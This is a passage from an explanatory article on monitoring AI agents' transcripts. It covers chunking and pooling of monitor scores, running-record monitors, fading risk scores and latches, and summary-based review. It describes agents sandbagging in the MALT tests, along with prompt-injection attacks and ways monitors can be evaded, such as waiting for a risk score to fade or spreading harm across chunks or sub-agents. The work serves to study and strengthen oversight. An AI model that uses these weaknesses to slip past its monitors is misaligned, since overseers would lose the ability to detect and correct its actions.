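All the transcripts fitted easily into the monitor's context window. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4.1 mini could find a planted fact anywhere in a window of that size. Judging an agent's conduct seems harder than retrieving a fact, because the monitor has to weigh many pieces of evidence. The researchers suggest that chunking helped most where the signs of sandbagging were concentrated in one stretch, because thousands of other tokens would otherwise dilute them. They saw examples that fitted this explanation but did not measure how concentrated the signs were.

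Length alone does not explain the results. Both versions caught more refusals in longer transcripts than in shorter ones. At about 55,000 tokens, the single pass caught roughly half of the refusals but almost none of the partial solutions.

The result is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one small monitor model, and stronger models may benefit less from reading in chunks. In every category except giving up, the agent had instructions to behave as it did, and the researchers removed those instructions before showing the transcript to the monitor. Agents that sandbag without being told to may leave different signs in the transcript.

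The comparison also used only one chunk size and one threshold. A chunked monitor has several chances to reach the threshold of 50, while a single pass has one. A fair comparison would set each threshold so that both versions had the same false-alarm rate per episode. The single pass might then have caught more, but most scores were close to 0 or 100, so a moderate change in the threshold might have made little difference.

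More importantly, nobody had marked where in each transcript the sandbagging took place, so none of it was known to be spread out. The experiment therefore could not measure how much chunking reduces detection of spread-out harm.

Both versions missed the same two categories, so the way a monitor reads is only part of the problem. People had reviewed these transcripts and recognised the behaviour, yet the monitor scored them close to zero. It may have lacked the ability or needed more precise instructions about what to look for. In another of Xu's tests, every leak included a stated value that was obviously the wrong kind for its field. Adding one sentence that told monitors to check for this raised their balanced accuracy from 59% to 84%.

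### Highest score or sum

The MALT experiment used the highest chunk score. A developer could instead add up the scores, and the better choice depends on how the harm is distributed across the chunks.

Suppose an episode has 50 chunks, and the scores of harmless chunks are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer accepts a false-alarm rate of 2% per episode.

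If the monitor uses the highest score, a harmless episode passes only when all 50 chunks stay below the threshold. With a false-alarm rate of *q* per chunk, this has a probability of (1 − *q*)⁵⁰, which must equal 0.98. So

*q* = 1 − 0.98^(1/50) ≈ 0.04%,

or about one harmless chunk in 2,500. A normal score exceeds 3.35 that often, so the threshold is 3.35.

If the monitor uses the sum, the total for a harmless episode has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.07. A normal variable is more than 2.05 standard deviations above its mean 2% of the time, so the threshold is 2.05 × 7.07 ≈ 14.5.

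Now suppose the harm raises the score of one chunk by 3:

- **Highest score:** The chunk passes 3.35 if its random part is above 0.35, which happens 36% of the time. Chance alarms on the other 49 chunks bring the total to about 38%.
- **Sum:** The random part of the total has to exceed 14.5 − 3 = 11.5, or 1.63 standard deviations. This happens 5% of the time.

Suppose instead that the harm raises every chunk by 0.5:

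- **Highest score:** Each chunk needs a random part above 2.85, which has a probability of 0.22%. The chance that at least one of the 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.9978⁵⁰ ≈ 10%.
- **Sum:** The average total is now 25. The random part only has to be above 14.5 − 25 = −10.5, or −1.48 standard deviations, which happens 93% of the time.

Adding up the chunk scores works badly when only one of the 50 chunks is harmful, because the total includes noise from the other 49. Taking the highest score works badly when the harm is spread across all 50 chunks, because it discards 49 of the weak signals. If every episode has 50 chunks, averaging gives the same verdicts as adding, since it only divides each total by 50.

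A monitor can also use both rules. If the developer sets each rule's false-alarm rate to 1%, the combined rate is at most 2%, by Boole's inequality. The thresholds rise to about 3.54 for the highest score and 16.4 for the sum. The monitor then catches at least 29% of episodes with one raised chunk and at least 89% of those with all chunks raised. A developer who doesn't know which kind of harm to expect loses much less this way than by choosing the wrong rule.

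### Harm in a stretch of chunks

Some harm falls between these extremes. If it raises the scores of ten neighbouring chunks by 1 each, the sum detects it 26% of the time and the highest score only 9%, leaving aside chance alarms on the other chunks.

A third rule averages the scores in every run of ten neighbouring chunks and uses the highest average. The average of ten scores has a standard deviation of 0.316, so a rise of 1 equals 3.16 standard deviations. An episode has 41 such runs, and a threshold of 3.29 standard deviations keeps false alarms at or below 2%. The run that exactly covers the harm then exceeds the threshold about 45% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the developer's guess about the length of the harmful stretch is far off.

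Researchers have used this rule for *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. A probe gives a score at each token, so its designers also have to pool many scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced the highest rolling average for this purpose and compared it with the plain average, the highest score, the last token's score, and two weighted averages.

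*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on long inputs took a lot of compute, so the researchers trained on short ones and looked for designs that would still work on long ones. Averaging over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage in a long input, so the probe misses it. Probes that used the highest score generalised better to long inputs, and the researchers also tried the highest weighted average over windows of ten tokens. They studied single prompts and conversations with users, not agents' transcripts, but the same dilution makes the sum catch only 5% of episodes with a single raised chunk.

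### How false alarms multiply

A threshold that works well for one chunk can be useless for a whole episode. If errors are independent, a 2% false-alarm rate per chunk becomes about 64% over a 50-chunk episode, which is why the per-chunk rate in the calculation had to fall to 0.04%.

The stricter threshold makes harm harder to catch. With 10 chunks, the threshold for the highest score is about 2.88, which catches a single chunk raised by 3 about 55% of the time. That rate falls to 36% with 50 chunks and 17% with 500. Cutting a transcript into smaller pieces helps only if the harmful piece then stands out enough to more than offset the higher threshold. The MALT results suggest that this can happen, but they cover only one chunk size, so they cannot show where the benefit ends.

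Checking prefixes repeatedly also gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Ten independent checks, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, would flag about 18% of harmless episodes. But successive prefixes share most of their text, so a monitor that misreads a harmless action at one check is likely to misread it again at the next. This concentrates the false alarms in fewer episodes, so the share of harmless episodes flagged is probably between 2% and 18%.

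Chunks from one episode are not fully independent either. They share a task, a codebase and a monitor with its own quirks, so an unusual but harmless job may get slightly high scores throughout. This does little harm to the highest-score rule, because the false alarms are again concentrated in fewer episodes, but it can badly inflate the sum.

Suppose the correlation between any two chunks in an episode is only 0.1. The standard deviation of the total is then

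√(50 + 50 × 49 × 0.1) = √295 ≈ 17.2,

compared with 7.07 before. If the developer keeps the threshold at 14.5, about 20% of harmless episodes will set off an alarm. Keeping the rate at 2% requires a threshold of 35.3, and the sum then catches only 27% of episodes in which every chunk is raised by 0.5, down from 93%. A monitor that adds up weak signals needs a threshold based on complete harmless episodes, since a calculation from single chunks can be badly wrong.

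### Defaults in a working scanner

Developers may not notice that they have chosen a pooling rule. The program Scout uses language models to scan agents' transcripts, and METR's *Running Scout Scans* describes how to use it at scale to look for behaviour such as sandbagging. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* explains that Scout splits a transcript only when it is too long for the scanning model. Each segment can fill up to 80% of the model's context window, and the model judges each one independently with the same prompt.

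For a model with a 200,000-token window, a segment can have up to 160,000 tokens, so Scout would split a 500,000-token transcript into at least four segments. For a model with a million-token window, it would not split the transcript at all. These defaults make the text fit, but accuracy starts to fall well before the window is full. A developer who wants shorter chunks can configure Scout for a smaller window.

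Scout's default rule for combining answers from different segments depends on the form of the answer, according to Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*. Scout flags the transcript if any segment gets a "yes", but it averages numerical scores. Suppose only one of four segments contains harm. A yes-or-no question might get one "yes" and three "no" answers, and Scout would report "yes". On a scale from 0 to 100, the same segments might score 90, 10, 10 and 10. Their average is 30, so a threshold of 50 would miss the harm. The developer can have Scout use the highest score instead, but has to know that the choice matters.

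Scout can also scan each sub-agent's work separately, however short it is, and it does not pool the results across agents. If one sub-agent shares a folder with a supplier and another saves a customer list there, the two actions may never appear in the same scan. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues examined, which had 79 sub-agents, scanning each one separately would split the transcript in far more places than the context window required.

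### Where to cut

A cut between two steps always keeps an action with its result. Monitoring software often cuts by messages or tokens instead, and an action and its result are usually separate messages. Suppose a transcript opens with one instruction and then alternates between actions and results. Every even-numbered message is then an action, and the message after it is the result, so chunks of 20 messages would separate an action from its result at every boundary.

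In the billing job, message 20 might be a command to run a clean-up script, and message 21 might show that the script deleted 300 live invoices. If one chunk ends at message 20 and the next begins at message 21, a monitor reading the first chunk sees a routine command, and a monitor reading the second sees missing invoices but no action that explains them. Either monitor could conclude that the agent did nothing wrong.

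Overlapping chunks keep short harmful patterns whole, and they keep an action together with its result if the two fit within the overlap. With chunks of 50,000 tokens and an overlap of 5,000, a transcript of 500,000 tokens needs 11 chunks, so the monitor reads 550,000 tokens, 10% more than the transcript contains.

However, when chunks overlap, a suspicious passage that appears in two of them can raise both scores, so adding the scores counts it twice. Taking the highest score avoids this.

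The alternative is to choose the boundaries by content. The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, sets a minimum and a maximum length for each chunk and defines safe places to cut, such as after a tool has returned a result or when the user gives a new instruction. The method cuts at the first safe place after the minimum length, or at the maximum length if there is no safe place before it.

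Suppose the minimum is 20 messages, the maximum is 30, and the last cut came after message 40. The next cut can come after message 60 at the earliest. If message 60 starts a test and message 61 contains the result, the method cuts after message 61 instead. If the agent has several tools running and the last result arrives only at message 75, the method has to cut after message 70, which still separates some actions from their results. A developer could combine the two approaches by adding an overlap whenever the method is forced to cut.

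The CodeArts team used these chunks to select training data for coding agents. A language model scored the quality of the work in each chunk, and the team reports that fixed-length cuts distorted the scores. But their benchmark results compare complete training methods, which also passed a short memory from each chunk to the next, so the results do not show how much the better boundaries contributed. The team did not apply the method to safety verdicts.

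Overlapping chunks and choosing boundaries carefully don't help a monitor connect steps that are far apart, and one of those steps is often the user's original instruction. Anthropic's auto mode often misjudged whether the user had given permission, and a monitor reading the seventh chunk of the billing job can't judge permission unless it knows what the company asked for. Copying 1,000 tokens of instructions into each of the nine later chunks would add 9,000 tokens, less than 2% of the total read. But the copies would go out of date if the user granted or withdrew permission later in the episode.

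## Monitors that keep a running record

A monitor can enforce a refund limit by carrying one number from step to step, and a ban on emailing after reading a confidential file by carrying one marker. Real jobs involve many such restrictions, so a developer can give the monitor a structured record with a fixed rule for updating each entry. Ordinary code can then maintain and check the record, which it could not do with a prose summary. For the billing job, the record might have four entries.

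| Entry | Update | Check before the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Total refunded | Add each refund | The new total is at most $500 |
| Most sensitive data read so far | Keep the higher of the old level and the new one | No outside email once the level is "confidential" |
| Permissions | Add when the user grants one, remove when the user withdraws it | The action's permission is on the list |
| Irreversible actions taken | Add 1 | A person approves any after the third |

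The monitor checks each action before it runs. If the action would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and leaves the record unchanged. Otherwise the action runs, and the monitor updates the record with the action and its result. For example, if the agent has refunded $480 and the monitor blocks another refund of $40, the total stays at $480, so a later refund of $20 can still pass.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a monitor with a running record can block every violation of a rule and nothing else if and only if each violation happens at a definite moment and the record holds enough to recognise it. The proof assumes correct answers to questions of meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data. The record can hold separate counters, such as one for the amount sent to each recipient each day.

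A monitor doesn't need a different record for every history. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) proves, for monitors with finitely many states, that the smallest exact record separates two histories only if the actions that may safely follow one differ from those that may safely follow the other. An agent that has refunded $300 in three payments can have the same record as one that has refunded $300 in ten payments, provided no rule depends on the number of payments.

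### What totals add to single checks

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, measured the benefit of counting across steps. Their monitor defends against attacker-written text that reaches the agent through web pages, files or tool results. Before the job starts, a language model turns the user's request into limits, such as "at most three emails", and ordinary code enforces them at every tool call.

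On the AgentDyn benchmark, attacks succeeded in 53.7% of attacked episodes with no defence and in 22.4% with limits on single actions. Adding limits on totals reduced this to 9.1%, and the agent still completed 65% of its tasks when nobody attacked it. On the telecoms part of the DTap benchmark, limits on totals helped much less, reducing successful attacks from 17.2% to 14.7%. How much these limits help depends on how often the harm involves repetition.

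Blocking an action can also change what the agent tries next. Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a language-model monitor that could block actions. The monitor prevented 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Replaying old transcripts through a new monitor cannot reveal this effect, because the agent in the transcript never reacts to the new monitor's blocks.

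### SafetyDrift's three-part record

The monitor in *SafetyDrift* keeps three entries:

- *Data exposure* (*d*) is the most sensitive data the agent has read, on a five-level scale from none to credentials.
- *Tool escalation* (*t*) is the most powerful kind of tool it has used, from reading through writing files and running code to using the network.
- *Reversibility* (*r*) is whether an action can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

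If the next action has levels *d*′, *t*′ and *r*′, the record changes as follows:

(*d*, *t*, *r*) → (max(*d*, *d*′), max(*t*, *t*′), *r*′).

There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible records. Twelve rules, applied in order, give each one a risk level: Safe, Mild, Elevated, Critical or Violated. If the agent in the billing job reads the customer list, which counts as sensitive, the level becomes Mild. It stays Mild when the agent saves a working copy. If the agent then sends an email, the record shows sensitive data, network use and an irreversible action, a combination the rules classify as Violated.

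The maximum rule does not track the order of events. If the agent emails a colleague about a meeting and then reads the customer list, the record combines sensitive data with network use, so the level is Critical. If the agent next permanently deletes a temporary file, the level becomes Violated, although no customer data has left the company. A marker that starts blocking emails only after the agent reads the list would avoid this mistake.

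### Predicting a violation

*SafetyDrift* aims to warn before a violation by modeling the risk level as a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of each next level depends only on the current one. The researchers collected 357 traces of an agent doing 40 kinds of office and technical tasks, and used 285 of the traces to estimate these probabilities.

| Current level | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
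|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

An agent at Mild can reach Violated within two steps in three ways. It can go there at once, stay at Mild and go there next, or pass through Elevated. The total chance is

0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.235.

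For *h* steps, the same calculation multiplies *h* copies of the table together and takes the entry from the current level to Violated. Starting from Mild, the rounded figures give about 45% over five steps, close to the published 46.3%.

The published five-step risk from Critical is oddly low, at 29.5%. Mild records came disproportionately from communication tasks, where violations were common, while Critical records came from every kind of task. The monitor therefore uses a separate table for each kind of task. The five-step risk in communication tasks is 85% from Mild and 97% from Elevated, but in system administration and debugging it is below 5% from every level. The monitor intervenes when the risk passes the threshold for that kind of task.

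### Why every agent "eventually" violates

*SafetyDrift* also concludes that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This follows from the model's assumptions, because every level has some route to Violated, nothing leads back out, and there is no state for finishing the task. An agent at Critical avoids a violation for *n* more steps with probability 0.93ⁿ, which is 0.07% after 100 steps. The paper attributes the result to entries that never fall, but a chain whose levels could fall would give the same result if every level kept a route to Violated and the agent never finished.

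Real agents finish their tasks. The traces averaged 8.3 steps, and 171 of the 357 contained no violation. Suppose that at each step, an agent at Critical had a 7% chance of a violation and a 10% chance of finishing safely. It would commit a violation before finishing in 7 ÷ (7 + 10) = 41% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that the useful figure is the chance of a violation within the task's expected length.

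### How much the detection figures show

On the other 72 traces, used as the test set, the monitor flagged 94.7% of episodes with a violation and 11.8% of those without one. The language-model judge that saw one action at a time flagged 52.6% and 38.2%, respectively. The monitor's warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation.

These figures are weak evidence of the record's value, because the labels come largely from the same rules as the record. For 85% of steps, fixed rules set the entries from the tool's name and the file's sensitivity, and a language model handled the rest. The monitor therefore had to predict when a record like its own would reach a certain value. The language-model judge had a different task, deciding whether an action was a safety violation.

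The rules also apply regardless of what a message contains. If the agent reads customer records and then emails a summary with no personal details, the trace can still count as a leak. The researchers acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks, which was 100%.

| Kind of task | Traces | Traces with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
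| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flagged every communication or data-handling task without reading any steps would catch 180 of the 186 violations, or 96.8%. It would also flag 20 of the 171 safe traces, or 11.7%. The test set had nearly the same mix of tasks and violations, so this rule would match the monitor's results there too. Because the monitor has access to the task type, its detection and false-alarm rates are no evidence that tracking the agent's steps helped. A better test would use only data-handling tasks, where a monitor has to tell 80 violations from 20 safe traces.

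Another result suggests caution about choosing a record's entries by how well they predict the next state. Removing the entry for data exposure made those predictions 7 percentage points more accurate, but the researchers kept it because without it, emailing a press release and emailing passwords would look the same in the record.

### When remembering the transcript is not enough

*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly pick a task, do it, store what they learned and start again. Each round is an *iteration*. Many safeguards reset when a new iteration begins, so an iteration is like a chunk that a judge reads without any record of earlier chunks.

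Their first result concerns a monitor whose inputs have the same probability distribution in harmful and harmless episodes. Its alarms depend only on those inputs, so they are equally likely in both kinds of episode, and its recall per episode equals its false-alarm rate per episode. To catch 99% of harmful episodes, the monitor would have to flag 99% of harmless ones, however capable it was.

Suppose an agent receives a refund request with a manager's approval in two otherwise identical episodes. In one, the manager has withdrawn the approval, but only the accounts team's register records this. A monitor that reads only the agent's transcript can't tell the episodes apart, but one that checks the register can.

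The condition is strong because everything the monitor sees must match across the whole episode, including any memories the agent recalls. Forgetting between iterations does not guarantee this, since a recalled memory may contain the revealing fact. Wu and colleagues do not claim that their test of harm assembled over several iterations meets the condition. When the condition holds, even a complete memory of the transcript would not help, unlike in the earlier file-and-email example, because the monitor needs evidence from elsewhere.

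Wu and colleagues built LoopHarness to collect such evidence. It keeps registers of approvals and rejected requests, checks whether anyone has altered the agent's stored memory, and compares claims about the agent's actions with the tool logs. It also counts risky irreversible actions and carries a risk score from one iteration to the next.

### Why a fading score reopens the gate

A risk score could fade so that one old alarm doesn't restrict the agent for ever. Let *r* be the strongest new evidence of an attack in an iteration, and let γ be the share of the old score that survives:

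new score = max(*r*, γ × old score).

Suppose the system blocks a sensitive task while the score is at least 0.5. An alarm sets the score to 0.8, γ is 0.7, and nothing suspicious follows. After one iteration the score is 0.56, so the task stays blocked. After two it is 0.392, so the system allows the task even though nobody has investigated the alarm.

An attacker therefore only has to wait for the score to fade, and the wait does not grow with the length of the episode. Slower fading lengthens the wait but doesn't remove the problem. If the score lost 1% per iteration, it would still fall below 0.5 after 47 iterations.

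Wu and colleagues tested this with 200 attacked episodes for each setting. The figures show how often the blocked task went through.

| Risk score | After a wait of 1 iteration | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets every iteration | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Keeps 70% each iteration | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Never fades | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The test confirms that the system follows the arithmetic, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers would wait or how often old alarms are false.

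Letting records expire is an established design. The security layer in *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026) gives each risk entry an expiry time, so raised risk is temporary. *ClawSentry* (2026) describes a monitor that drops high-risk events after a configurable period, set to 300 seconds in its benchmark mode. Expiry makes sense for a rate limit, such as a cap on calls to one tool within a minute, because older calls don't count toward it. It is unsafe for a fact that stays relevant, such as the agent having read a password.

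A sum that fades has a related weakness, because it can limit the rate of harm but not the total. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tracks an agent's departure from its task with a score that multiplies the old total by γ and adds the latest deviation. If the score starts at zero and each step adds the same amount *u*, it approaches *u* ÷ (1 − γ) but never reaches it. If refunds were tracked this way with γ = 0.9, a $40 refund at every step would bring the score towards $400, so it would never reach a $500 limit, even after a thousand refunds. The paper uses this score alongside a threshold for single steps to detect drift, not to enforce a budget.

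LoopHarness combines fading with a *latch*. Once a fixed rule detects a specific breach, such as a rejected request returning without a new approval, the score stops fading for the rest of the episode. Weaker evidence still fades, so an attacker who avoids triggering the latch can still wait for the score to fade. An action's potential impact does not affect the score, because an authorised deletion can be drastic without being suspicious.

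### A limit on irreversible actions

Wu and colleagues also prove that the average number of unauthorised irreversible actions in an episode is at most

*B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/δ.

The system halts when its count of risky irreversible actions reaches *B*. At most *m* irreversible actions can happen in one iteration, or between two checks of the count. A final checker has at least a δ chance of catching an iteration that contains an unauthorised action the fixed rules accepted.

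The first part, *B* + *m* − 1, covers actions that break the fixed rules. At the last check before the system halts, the count is at most *B* − 1, and at most *m* more actions can follow. The second part covers actions that the fixed rules wrongly accept. If the checker has at least probability δ of catching each iteration that contains such actions, the average number of these iterations, including the one it catches, is at most 1/δ, and each contains at most *m* actions.

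With *B* = 3, *m* = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 4 + 4 = 8 actions, however many iterations the agent runs. With δ = 0.01, the limit rises to 204. Even eight actions may be too many if one of them can destroy the only copy of a database.

The proof assumes that every irreversible action passes through the system's gate, that nothing, including a restart, lowers the count during the episode, and that the checker has at least a δ chance of success after every possible history. The last assumption is the hardest to verify. In tests with attackers who knew the system and adapted to it, LoopHarness countered at least 51% of attempts in every variation, but 39% when the checker was the same model as the agent. None of these attacks ultimately succeeded. The percentages do not measure δ, because they cover attempts of every kind. The first part of the limit is more dependable, since it requires neither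 a language model nor the latch.

### What LoopHarness achieved and what it cost

The main test had 1,000 attacked episodes of ten iterations for each system, and a harmless version of each.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless target tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Safeguards that reset each iteration | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| The same, with a fading risk score | 97.6% | 97.3% |
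| The same, with a checker that reads only the final answer | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| The same, with an audit after the episode | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| LoopHarness | 0.1% | 96.9% |

The researchers designed five families of attack, each to break a rule that one of LoopHarness's five components enforces. With all five components in place, no family succeeded more than 0.5% of the time. Removing the component that a family targeted raised that family's success rate to at least 96%. The harmful action was an ordinary benchmark task, and in most families only a record from outside the current iteration revealed the problem. The other systems did not keep that record, so attacks on them succeeded at nearly the same rate as harmless tasks. The table shows that each component does its intended job, but not how LoopHarness would handle harms that its designers had not considered.

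A second test used attacks that left evidence within the iterations. Over 20 iterations, 6.2% of 485 attacks succeeded against ordinary safeguards, and none succeeded against LoopHarness. This smaller gain is probably a better guide to LoopHarness's value when ordinary safeguards already have access to much of the evidence.

The latch also creates a new weakness. In a test where the attacker's only aim was to trigger the latch, no LoopHarness episode completed all its tasks, while every episode with ordinary safeguards did. LoopHarness completed every task in the harmless episodes of the second test, so the failures begin once something sets the latch. An honest mistake that broke the same rule could have the same effect, because the system has no way to clear the latch.

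### Records for harms that nobody foresaw

A counter for refunds will miss harm caused by sharing a folder, so a developer who can't list the harms in advance can instead record how unusual the agent's behaviour is. Du and colleagues count tool calls, tokens, and calls that change data or contact third parties. Their monitor compares these counts with past runs of similar tasks and intervenes when any of them exceeds the 95th percentile. About 5% of past runs exceeded each of the three thresholds, so up to about 15% of similar harmless episodes could trigger at least one.

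After each intervention, the monitor asks the agent to reconsider and multiplies that threshold by 1.5, so three interventions raise it to 3.4 times its original value. These increases avoid constant interruptions, but they mean the thresholds cannot certify an episode. Adding the thresholds to the other limits reduced successful attacks on AgentDyn from 5.9% to 1.4%, but it also reduced the share of attacked episodes in which the agent completed the user's task from 63.6% to 57.3%. On the telecoms tasks, the thresholds prevented no further attacks.

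Another approach is to compare the agent's behaviour with its assignment. A monitor by He and colleagues records whether the agent stays within its role, still pursues the user's goal, and has evidence for what it does. A language model fills in a form about each step, and fixed rules update the record. This could catch an agent that starts reading staff files during the billing job, even if nobody had written a rule about staff files.

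They tested the monitor on 248 episodes averaging 7.9 steps. With the two larger language models, its F1 score for detecting drift was above 93% on all three benchmarks. F1 is high only if the monitor catches most drifting episodes and most of its alarms are correct. At most 4.2% of harmless episodes triggered an alarm. The monitor did much worse when the agent carried on after finishing, or appeared to check its work without settling anything. Across benchmarks and models, scores for these cases ranged from 0% to 98.4%, with a median of 18.2%. The best results came from desktop tasks, where completion is usually visible on screen. In financial and medical research, unnecessary checking looks much like careful work.

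A monitor can also keep the most suspicious original messages and interpret them later. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared this with two other ways of detecting attacks spread over many sessions, using the same language model for all three.

| What the model read | Original attacks caught | Attacks caught after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 |
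| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 |
| The 50 highest-ranked messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 |

The rewording was meant to make each session look harmless. On the reworded attacks, the short list caught six more attacks than the full log, but it missed one that the full log caught. Because there were only 26 attacks, Azarafrooz treats the results as directional. The original attacks had 22 to 40 messages each, so every message in an attack should fit in a list of 50. The list's small advantage on the original attacks may therefore come from its different instructions to the model rather than from leaving out distractions.

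Any of these general records can miss a harm that looks ordinary, so a developer should also keep the full transcript. When somebody discovers a new kind of harm, the developer can review old transcripts, work out which fact would have revealed it, and add that fact to the record for future jobs.

### Clearing the record

Security researchers have long faced the problem of records that only become stricter. In *information-flow control*, data carries a label for its sensitivity, and anything made from the data inherits the label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies this to agents by labelling messages, tool results and stored variables, and checking the labels before each tool call. A summary that draws on a confidential file becomes confidential, even if it contains nothing secret. As labels spread, the system blocks more harmless work, a problem known as *label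 creep*.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in groups of agents. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a high-sensitivity label or ran under one. In tasks of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, sending all messages through a central agent raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links, because the central agent picked up labels from messages it only passed on. Labels spread less when a few dedicated agents held the sensitive tools. Dividing the work among more agents also helped, but it created more links to monitor. Even the best arrangement left some unnecessary restrictions, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to remove labels.

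An agent can sometimes avoid the label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a system in which the agent can handle a document without reading it. The agent can open the document if necessary, but it then takes on the label and faces more restrictions. In the billing job, the agent could attach an invoice to an email for its owner without reading the invoice, and remain free to write to other people.

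When the agent does need the information, somebody must be able to relax the restriction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes *declassification*, which permits the release of restricted data, from *endorsement*, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. For example, a manager declassifies a summary by letting the agent send it to a supplier, and endorses a supplier's letter by letting the agent act on the bank details in it.

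A narrower permission removes less protection. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a release that works only once, for one agent, one destination and one exact piece of content. If the manager approves this week's summary for the supplier, the agent still cannot send next week's summary to the supplier or send this week's to anyone else. Resetting the whole record to "nothing confidential read" would permit both, even though the agent still has the customer list in its context.

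The same principle suggests how to clear a latch. Wu and colleagues call for a clearance that is explicit, authenticated and limited in scope, but did not build one. After an alarm about a rejected refund, for example, a manager could approve that refund without lifting the restriction on others. Neither the agent nor any text it reads should be able to grant the clearance. Restoring an older copy of the agent's memory should not clear the record either, and LoopHarness already prevents this by leaving its counters unchanged.

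Some entries can safely change without anyone's approval because the rule allows it. A daily spending limit resets at midnight, and a reversed refund restores the budget if the limit applies to the net total. For other entries, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a person can authorise the exception. But if the monitor asks for approval too often, people may approve without thinking, as many do with Claude Code's permission prompts.

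## Summarising chunks and judging the summaries

A monitor can use a language model to summarise each chunk in a few hundred tokens, usually under set headings such as what the user wanted and what the agent changed. A language model then reads all the summaries together and judges the episode. By contrast, pooled scores reduce each chunk to a number, and a rule-based record keeps only the facts its designers chose in advance.

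Reading the summaries adds little to the total. If a 500,000-token transcript has ten chunks and each summary has 400 tokens, the summaries total 4,000 tokens. A monitor that works during the episode can reread every summary so far after each chunk, which adds up to 400 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 22,000 tokens. Including one reading of each chunk, it reads 522,000 tokens, compared with 2.75 million for a monitor that rereads the transcript so far after each chunk.

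### What summaries can show that scores cannot

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic monitored a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. In one example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

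Suppose two users each request 300 clicks, and a classifier gives every request a risk score of 5 out of 100. Both users have a maximum and average score of 5 and a total of 1,500, so they can't be distinguished by any way of pooling the scores. Summaries could show that one user clicked through the pages of a single unfinished website while the other clicked adverts on forty sites, and a model that reads the summaries together can detect the difference.

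Summaries can also expose a combination harm when its two steps fall in different chunks. In the billing job, one summary might record that the agent gave the supplier access to a folder called "Samples", and a later one that it saved the customer list there. The second-stage model can then spot the leak. This doesn't require anyone to plan an entry for shared folders, but the summariser has to mention the folder both times.

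### Anthropic's system

Anthropic's monitor summarised *interactions*, each made up of a prompt and Claude's response. An interaction could contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, while its summary was a few hundred tokens of text. The summary covered the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. Hundreds of summaries fitted into one context window, so a model could combine them into a report on overall usage, typically for a single user. One report could therefore cover many episodes, but a developer can use the same method on one episode by summarising each chunk and then combining the summaries.

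The usage report broke down the user's activity, analysed possible harms and cited representative interactions. The model also assigned each report to a tier of harm, using definitions and examples from Anthropic, so that staff knew which reports to review. It was instructed to flag clearly harmful use even if no definition covered it, and so it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

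A reviewer first read the usage report. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The cited interactions let them check the model's conclusion against the original text, and the sample helped show whether those interactions were typical.

Anthropic's staff also compared individual summaries with the original interactions, some from internal tests and some from real use. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether the interaction was harmful.

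These percentages are ratings of individual summaries, not detection rates for harm that builds up across interactions. A detail can look unimportant in one interaction and matter only when read alongside another interaction. A rater would probably accept "sent the supplier a sample invoice" as a complete summary of the early part of the billing job, even though it leaves out the shared folder.

Sumers and colleagues found the usage reports highly reliable. They also measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against reviewers' judgements, but published neither figure. Reviewers opened the original interactions only when a report looked suspicious, so the process was better suited to finding false alarms than misses. If the summaries had left out the harm, the report would have looked clean and nobody would have checked the interactions behind it. Reading a random sample of interactions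 behind clean reports would help measure these misses, but Anthropic considers human review of unflagged traffic a potential privacy problem and impractical at its scale.

### What a summary leaves out

How much an omission matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a summariser keeps each detail 80% of the time, independently of the others. If a user clicks 300 adverts, the summaries will still mention about 240 of the clicks, which is plenty to reveal the pattern. The leak through the shared folder depends on two specific details, and both survive only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If a harm depends on five details, all five survive about 33% of the time.

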